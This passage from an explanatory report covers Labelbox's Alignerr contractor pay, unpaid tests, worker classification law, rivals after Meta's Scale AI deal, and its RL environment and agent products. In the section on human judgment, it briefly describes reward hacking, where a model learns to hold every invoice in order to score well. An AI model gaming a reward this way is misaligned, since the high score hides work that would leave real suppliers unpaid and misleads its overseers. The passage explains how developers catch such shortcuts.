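Alignerr's job ads show a similar range. The data labeling specialist ad offers $40 to $120 an hour for 10 to 40 hours a week. The site hosting the ad lists a salary of $166,000, which is roughly the $80 midpoint multiplied by the 2,080 hours in a full-time year. Someone working ten hours every week of the year at that rate would earn $41,600.

In the 2025 report, Labelbox predicted that elite trainers would earn $150 to $250 an hour within 18 months, or by January 2027. The pay in the data labeling ad is well below that, but the ad is for general work, so it is weak evidence of what Alignerr offers its most specialized experts.

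All of these are rates for paid hours. A contractor's effective hourly rate also takes account of time spent on unpaid tests, training and waiting:

effective hourly rate = total pay / (paid hours + unpaid hours)

A contractor who works 20 paid hours at $60 an hour and spends 5 hours on unpaid tests would receive $1,200 for 25 hours, or $48 an hour. If Alignerr paid only for accepted tasks and rejected a tenth of her work, she would receive $1,080, or $43.20 an hour.

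The length of the project matters too. If she worked 100 paid hours, the same five hours of tests would lower her rate only to about $57. The tests lower the hourly rate most for people who lose a project early, and anyone who takes them and never gets a project earns nothing.

### What contractors report

Unpaid tests were the most common complaint on Alignerr's Reddit forum in April and May 2026, according to Pietro R. Contractors typically described a short paid trial followed by an unpaid second test of three to six hours. Some reported a third unpaid stage. He did not count the complaints, and people with a grievance are more likely to post on such a forum. But Alignerr acknowledges in *Why is the pay rate not visible* that "a few projects in their evaluation phase are unpaid" and advises contractors not to start until they are sure of the rate. Pietro R. wrote that Labelbox had not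 publicly addressed the complaints.

Some contractors who passed every stage said that Alignerr dropped them within two weeks, giving reasons such as "calibration drift" or "fit". An anonymous Glassdoor reviewer, in *Unprofessional experience* (2025), described losing the role just after completing the paperwork, with no explanation beyond a vague reference to "Section 5" of the agreement. Pietro R. linked the worsening complaints to the Upcraft purchase, but the Glassdoor review appeared nine months before the purchase. Automated recruiting therefore can't have started the sudden removals, though it may have made them more common.

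Other reviews are favorable. A Glassdoor reviewer in January 2026 liked that humans checked the assessments and still found projects for people who had failed one. On Trustpilot, Alignerr had a four-star rating from more than 2,000 reviews, according to Real Ways to Earn Money Online's *Alignerr Review*. Most of the praise was for the onboarding, particularly the interview with Zara, so many of the reviewers may never have done paid work, which makes the rating poor evidence about the job itself. Glassdoor and Reddit have a different bias, since contractors who have had a few ordinary weeks have little reason to post.

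Contractors can work from home and choose their hours. Labelbox sets no minimum and says some work 5 to 10 hours a week and others up to 40. It also says contractors described the work as intellectually rewarding and meaningful in an internal survey, but it published no figures from that survey. Gaps in work matter more to people with less income from elsewhere. A pharmacist with a hospital job can earn good money in the evenings and manage when no tasks are available, while someone who has left a job for Alignerr may be unable to pay the rent.

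The more careful research concerns data workers in general or Alignerr's rivals. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on more than 50 in-depth interviews with contractors for Outlier, which Scale AI owns, and for its competitors. It reports that Outlier mostly did not pay for training and meetings. The Pulitzer Center (2025) published an investigation of Mindrift, a platform that had posted more than 5,770 job ads in about four months. Many of its workers described waiting weeks or months for tasks.

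In a survey of US data workers by CWA, a communications workers' union, 52% believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs and 36% believed they were training it to replace their own. Alignerr also relies on freelancers and irregular orders, so the research on its rivals makes the complaints about Alignerr more believable, though it can't show how many Alignerr contractors have the same problems.

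### Contractor status and lawsuits

California employers must pay employees at least the minimum wage for every hour worked, along with overtime and work expenses. Independent contractors have none of these rights. Whether a worker is an employee or a contractor therefore affects who bears the cost of unpaid training.

California law presumes that a worker is an employee. Under the ABC test, which the state's Supreme Court adopted in 2018 and the legislature wrote into law the following year, a company that wants to treat the worker as a contractor must prove all three of these conditions:

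- **A:** The worker is free from the company's control and direction, both under the contract and in practice.
- **B:** The work is outside the usual course of the company's business.
- **C:** The worker customarily runs an independent trade or business of the same kind.

On condition A, Labelbox could argue that Alignerrs choose their hours and may decline projects. A contractor could answer that Alignerr tracks their time, rates their work and makes them follow its community rules. Condition B looks hardest for Labelbox to meet because Alignerrs produce the human feedback that Labelbox sells. Labelbox could describe itself as a marketplace, but that description fits Alignerr Connect better than the managed service. Whether condition C is met would depend on the person. A freelance translator with her own clients might meet it for translation work, while a hospital pharmacist with no consulting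 business probably would not.

The test would not cover everyone in the network. California exempts some occupations under certain conditions and judges them by an older test with more factors. Its employment law also generally protects people who work in the state, and many Alignerrs live abroad.

Clarkson Law Firm has advertised an investigation that names Alignerr. Law firms use such ads to look for possible plaintiffs, and the ad is not itself a lawsuit. Simplify's *Alignerr* lists a trade-secrets case from November 2025 that is unrelated to contractors' pay. Labelbox is the plaintiff, and the defendants include V7, another seller of data-labeling software.

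Contractors sued Scale AI, alleging that it had misclassified and underpaid them, and the company reportedly agreed to a $12.5 million settlement. Clarkson sued Surge AI on behalf of workers in May 2025, alleging that it had misclassified them and failed to pay them for training. The Scale AI settlement gives Labelbox some idea of what such a claim can cost, but it sets no precedent on whether people who do this work are employees.

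## Labelbox and its rivals after Meta's investment in Scale AI, 2025 to 2026

Labelbox competes for experts and customers with Scale AI and Surge AI, the two companies that faced those lawsuits. Such suppliers pay experts to help produce preference data, rubrics and simulated tasks, which they sell to the frontier labs. In *The Data Factory*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Sharma said each Western frontier lab spends over $1 billion a year on training data. He has an interest in making the market look large, but labs are known to have placed orders worth hundreds of millions of dollars with single suppliers.

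Labs usually buy from several suppliers. One supplier may have fifty cardiologists available in a week when another has none. A lab can also send the same trial batch to two suppliers and give the main order to whichever does better. Switching suppliers is easy. Sacra's *Meta's Scale stake triggers customer exodus* cites Handshake, another supplier, which describes data labeling as a commodity service with low switching costs.

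A supplier learns a lot about its customers. From the order for 5,000 comparisons of drug advice, Labelbox would know that the lab was working on medical questions, what the lab considered a good answer and where its unreleased model went wrong. A competing lab would find this useful. Splitting the work among several suppliers limits what each one can see, but the lab still has to trust all of them not to pass on what they learn.

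Employees can also take such information with them when they leave. In September 2025, Scale sued its rival Mercor, as Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025) reported. Scale alleged that a former executive, who had joined Mercor the month before, had given Mercor over a hundred confidential files, some of them about Scale's plans for a major customer.

### Meta's deal with Scale AI

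In June 2025, Meta agreed to invest $14.3 billion in Scale and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, for a new "superintelligence" unit, according to Fortune (2025). Meta received a 49% stake, which valued Scale at about $29 billion. One of Scale's investors described the deal as essentially an exit in Newcomer's *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang in the Driver's Seat With Meta Deal*.

Google and OpenAI, both Scale customers, compete with Meta. Google was Scale's largest client and accounted for $150 million of Scale's $870 million revenue in 2024. Verdict, citing Reuters, reported that Google had planned to spend $200 million with Scale in 2025 but intended to leave and was talking to Scale's competitors. OpenAI was also phasing out its work with Scale.

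Bloomberg Law's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup's Independence After Meta Deal* (2025) reported that Jason Droege, Scale's interim chief executive, said Meta had no preferential access to anything. Fewer than a dozen of Scale's 1,500 employees had followed Wang to Meta, according to Tech Edition (2025). But customers couldn't easily check Scale's internal safeguards, and they had other suppliers to choose from.

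Those suppliers described a rush of interest. Snorkel AI's head, Alex Ratner, reported dozens of inquiries and "tens of millions of dollars" in potential deals within about a week, according to Bloomberg Law's *Scale AI Rivals See Customer Demand Surge After Meta Investment* (2025). Turing's chief executive called the week "completely insane" in a report carried by VnExpress, which also listed Labelbox among Scale AI's rivals.

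Sharma told Reuters that Labelbox would probably gain hundreds of millions of dollars in new revenue by the end of the year from customers leaving Scale. This was ambitious. If Google had spread the $200 million it planned to pay Scale evenly over 2025, about $110 million would have remained by mid-June. Even winning all of that would not have met Sharma's prediction, and Labelbox was competing for the work with at least half a dozen companies. Sacra names Handshake and Surge as companies that benefited.

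Scale seems to have lost less than the first reports suggested. It cut 14% of its staff after the deal, according to Gizmodo's *AI Startups and the Case of the Allegedly Missing Trade Secrets*, but Komo's *AI data infrastructure* puts its 2025 revenue at about $2 billion, more than double the 2024 figure. The revenue figure is weak evidence because Komo is an undated company directory and its number matches the target Scale had set before the deal. Some of the growth may also have come from Meta.

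### The main competitors

The table gives dated figures for Labelbox and seven rivals. Scale's revenue comes from Komo, and Reuters reported Surge's revenue and the valuation Surge was seeking. Invisible's valuation comes from Bloomberg Law's *Scale AI Rival Invisible Technologies Valued at Over $2 Billion* (2025), and Snorkel's comes from Deutscher's *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation* (2026). The other figures come from the companies themselves.

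| Company | What it sells | Revenue | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelbox | Expert data, evaluations, RL environments, agents for businesses | Not published | $1.25 billion before new money, October 2026 |
| Scale AI | Labeled data, human feedback, RL environments, AI applications | About $2 billion, 2025 | $29 billion, June 2025 |
| Surge AI | Expert human feedback | Over $1 billion, 2024 | Seeking over $15 billion, July 2025 |
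| Mercor | Experts recruited for labs' projects | About $500 million annual rate, late 2025 | $10 billion, October 2025 |
| Turing | Coding data and expert feedback | About $300 million annual rate, 2024 | $2.2 billion, March 2025 |
| Invisible | Expert training data, business automation | $134 million, 2024 | Over $2 billion, September 2025 |
| Handshake | Experts from its job network for students and graduates | – | $3.5 billion, January 2022 |
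| Snorkel AI | Expert datasets and software for building them | – | $3.5 billion, September 2026 |

These valuations come from very different markets, and Handshake's predates its AI data business. Snorkel is the fairest comparison for Labelbox because the two raised money within a month of each other. Both began by selling software for producing training data, and investors valued Snorkel at nearly three times as much as Labelbox.

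Revenue is harder to compare. If a lab pays a supplier $100 for an hour of a pharmacist's time and the pharmacist receives $70, the supplier may report $100 in revenue but keep only $30 to cover its other costs. A software company with the same revenue would usually keep much more.

### Which labs use Labelbox

Labelbox claims to work with over 90% of leading US AI labs. It claimed over 80% when it announced the Upcraft purchase in February 2026, according to TechIntelPro. It has not published a list of these labs or defined "leading". If there are ten or fewer leading US labs, "over 90%" would mean all of them. Working with a lab could also mean anything from one small trial to a year of large orders.

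The best outside confirmation comes from Meta, which was using Labelbox despite owning almost half of Scale. In Meta's paper on the GIM benchmark, Patel and colleagues thank Labelbox for "providing annotation support" and credit two other research teams with contributing 50 prompts each. An earlier version of the web page for Horizon, Labelbox's business in RL environments, credits Labelbox with all 820 problems, including the "original prompt creation", but at least 100 of them seem to have come from elsewhere.

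Most of what is known about Google's use of Labelbox comes from Labelbox's own announcements about Vertex AI. These cover evaluations for cloud customers, so they don't establish that Google trains its Gemini models on Labelbox data.

Labelbox claimed more than 400 customers in October 2026, but its current Horizon page, *Environments for post-training, at scale*, lists "250+", even though the page includes a test from November. The lower number may be out of date, or it may leave out some businesses that buy Labelbox's other products.

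### Practicing office work in a simulation

Preference data works well for training models to write answers, but an agent that processes invoices may take dozens of steps in several programs, and a mistake in the third step may not cause a problem until the thirtieth. Labs want such agents to learn by trial and error, but no company would let a half-trained model practice on its real accounts. Horizon's WorldSim system instead simulates a business's software, including email, chat, customer records and programming tools, and fills it with realistic data.

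One of Labelbox's examples is a three-way invoice match, in which a clerk compares an order, a delivery receipt and an invoice before paying. An expert in accounts payable describes the task, the standard for good work, and awkward cases such as partial deliveries. Labelbox then builds the simulated accounting system, inbox, spreadsheets and grader. The numbers and scoring rules below are hypothetical.

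A company has ordered 100 pumps at $40 each. The supplier delivers 80 but sends an invoice for 100 at $42, or $4,200, when the company owes only $3,200. The inbox also contains a second copy of an older invoice that the company has already paid.

The model opens the new invoice, searches the accounting system for the order and finds the warehouse receipt. It compares the three in a spreadsheet, puts the invoice on hold with a note about the problems, and emails the supplier to ask for a corrected one. It recognizes the older invoice as a duplicate and leaves it alone.

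When the model finishes, a program inspects the accounting system. It awards 0.2 points for a hold that records the missing pumps, 0.2 for recording the wrong price and 0.2 for not paying the duplicate. The program can't easily assess the email's quality, so the expert writes a rubric with four criteria worth 0.1 each: the email should mention the missing pumps, mention the price, ask for a corrected invoice and avoid accusing the supplier of fraud. A language model can apply this rubric to each attempt. The reward is the total, up to 1, but paying the duplicate reduces it to zero.

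The lab has its model try the same task several times. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method that Labelbox used in a demonstration with a finance agent, each attempt's reward r is compared with the average for the group:

advantage = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose four attempts earn 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0. Their average is 0.45 and their standard deviation is about 0.34, so their advantages are about +1.3, +0.4, −0.4 and −1.3. Training makes the actions in the first two attempts more likely and those in the last two less likely. It reinforces the second attempt despite its clear faults because that attempt scored above average.

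If all four attempts had earned the same reward, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing. A useful task therefore can't be so hard that the model always fails or so easy that it always succeeds. Labelbox adjusts the difficulty to a target that the lab sets for pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then:

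pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 20% of the time has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts (its pass@5). It fails often enough to have room to improve, but a small group of attempts will usually include a success it can learn from.

### Where human judgment remains

No accountant has to watch these attempts, but the model can learn only what the accountant's task and grading rules reward. If every new invoice in the simulation contained an error, the model could learn to put all invoices on hold. It would score well in training but leave a real company's suppliers unpaid. Someone has to notice this and add correct invoices that the model must pay. Labelbox's *RL environments for faster, better learning* describes a similar process, in which developers run agents through a task, look for shortcuts and blind spots, change the task or the checks, and run it again.

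Experts also review finished tasks and compare whole attempts when quality is hard to put into a rubric. For example, two financial models may both contain the right numbers, but only one may be laid out so that a colleague could use it. These comparisons are again preference data, but for a long piece of work instead of a single answer.

An accountant's invoice task can be used to score thousands of attempts, whereas a pharmacist's comparison in ordinary preference work produces only one record. A lab can therefore pay more for each hour of a good expert's time, but it may need fewer hours of routine rating. If labs move more of their budgets to environments, many people registered with Alignerr may find less work even as Labelbox grows.

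Labelbox has published one test of whether its data improves a model. It trained a small model, Inkling 2 Small, on some of its science and engineering tasks, then tested it on others that weren't in the training data. The model's first-attempt success rate rose from 5.2% to 21.5%. Labelbox ran the test itself and didn't compare its data with a rival's, which a lab choosing a supplier would most want to see.

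Scale AI sells a similar product called Enterprise Atlas. Its *RL Environments* describes one simulation based on the anonymized records of a real mobile game studio with 51 employees. The simulation covers ten software systems, and some tasks require more than 500 tool calls. Real records contain odd mistakes and half-finished conversations that a designer might not think to invent, so using them could be an advantage over WorldSim's "realistic" data. Neither company has published a direct comparison.

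### Recursion

Labelbox sells the same methods to ordinary businesses through Recursion. In June 2026, Labelbox's *Introducing Recursion* presented it as a way to train specialist models on a company's own work. According to Simplify's *Labelbox*, the company opened Recursion Managed Agents to businesses on October 8, after using it internally for 51 agents across 11 teams. A customer sets a goal, a trigger such as a new support ticket, and criteria for acceptable work. One agent divides the job among others, and a separate grader checks the result and can send it back.

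The main evidence for the specialist models is a finance test that compared a tuned version of Qwen, an openly available model, with a version more than ten times its size. The small model solved 37% of tasks on the first attempt, while the large one solved 20%. Labelbox highlighted only this result. The small model's average reward was slightly lower, at 0.23 against 0.25, so its work was not better overall.

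With Recursion, Labelbox is selling software to companies outside the AI industry, as it did in 2018. This also reduces its dependence on a few labs that can easily switch suppliers. But Labelbox now competes with some of those labs, which sell agents to the same businesses.

### The Series E and claims of growth

On October 14, 2026, Labelbox announced a Series E round of more than $100 million. Infinitum Partners led the round, and the other investors included Wipro Ventures, Andreessen Horowitz and B Capital, according to Bipsiq's *Labelbox Raises Over $100 Million in Series E Funding* (2026). Labelbox plans to spend the money on research, engineering and larger teams for Horizon and Recursion.

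The $100 million total combines equity, meaning shares sold to investors, with a credit facility, from which Labelbox can borrow. Labelbox has not disclosed the split. The $1.25 billion valuation is "pre-money", meaning that it excludes the new investment. Labelbox would be worth $1.29 billion after selling $40 million of shares, or $1.35 billion after selling $100 million. Simplify's figure of $288.9 million for Labelbox's total funding counts the whole $100 million as money raised, including credit that Labelbox may never use.

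Labelbox's pre-money valuation was about 50% higher than Forge's estimate for its Series D in January 2022. That is a modest rise over almost five years, a period in which Mercor, founded in 2023, reached a valuation of $10 billion.

Labelbox also announced that it had become profitable in 2026 and was growing more than fivefold year over year. It published no accounts and did not say what had grown, which could be revenue, new orders or sales of a single product. "Profitable" could describe a full year or only a few months.

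Labelbox's own figures allow a rough estimate of its size. If it pays experts the $50 to $75 an hour cited in its economic report for the 250,000 hours a month cited in its undated job ad, those payments would total $150 million to $225 million a year. Labelbox would need more revenue than that to be profitable. Average pay may be lower, though, if much of the work goes to generalists or to people in countries with lower wages.

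The estimate makes Sharma's 2025 forecast look too optimistic. If Labelbox had gained even $200 million in revenue that year and then grown fivefold, it would now be taking in over $1 billion a year. Investors are unlikely to have valued a profitable company growing that fast at little more than one year's revenue, when Meta's deal valued Scale at more than 14 times the revenue it expected for 2025. If Labelbox's revenue is instead around $300 million and has grown fivefold, it was only about $60 million a year earlier. Labelbox probably won business after the Meta deal, but much less in 2025 than Sharma predicted, unless the fivefold growth refers to something other than revenue.
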